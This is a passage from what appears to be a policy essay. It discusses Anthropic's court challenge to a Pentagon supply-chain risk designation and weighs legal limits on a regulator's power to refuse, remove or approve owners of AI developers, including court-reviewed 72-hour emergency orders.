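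In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

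### Limits on the power to refuse

A closed list of grounds would have excluded the Pentagon's argument about trust. But the supply chain laws already defined the risks they covered, and the two courts still reached opposite results on much the same facts. Officials can also apply a list selectively. Large developers file so much paperwork that an official looking for a false statement would have a good chance of finding one.

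An independent commission would make it harder, but not impossible, for a president to dictate decisions. The FCC has several commissioners with fixed terms, yet its staff ordered the early review of ABC's licences after the president had attacked the network.

Congress could instead make the regulator ask a court before removing anyone. ARI proposes a similar check for emergency orders against dangerous AI systems. The orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That standard would protect a founder whom the government merely disliked, but a regulator could seldom meet it if the only danger was the founder's private plans.

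Ordinary judicial review depends on how far judges defer to the government. Judge Lin blocked one designation about a month after Hegseth announced it. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other because it was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A regulator that called an owner a threat to national security could expect similar deference.

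Judicial review also mainly helps people whom the regulator has refused. A government can favour its friends by approving them, and under bank law neither the target bank nor members of the public can appeal an approval. Congress could let state attorneys general or the developer's directors challenge an approval, though this would cause some delay. With a closed list of grounds for refusal, they would win only if the buyer had lied, hidden something or committed a serious crime, so a rich ally of the president with a clean record would still get the company.
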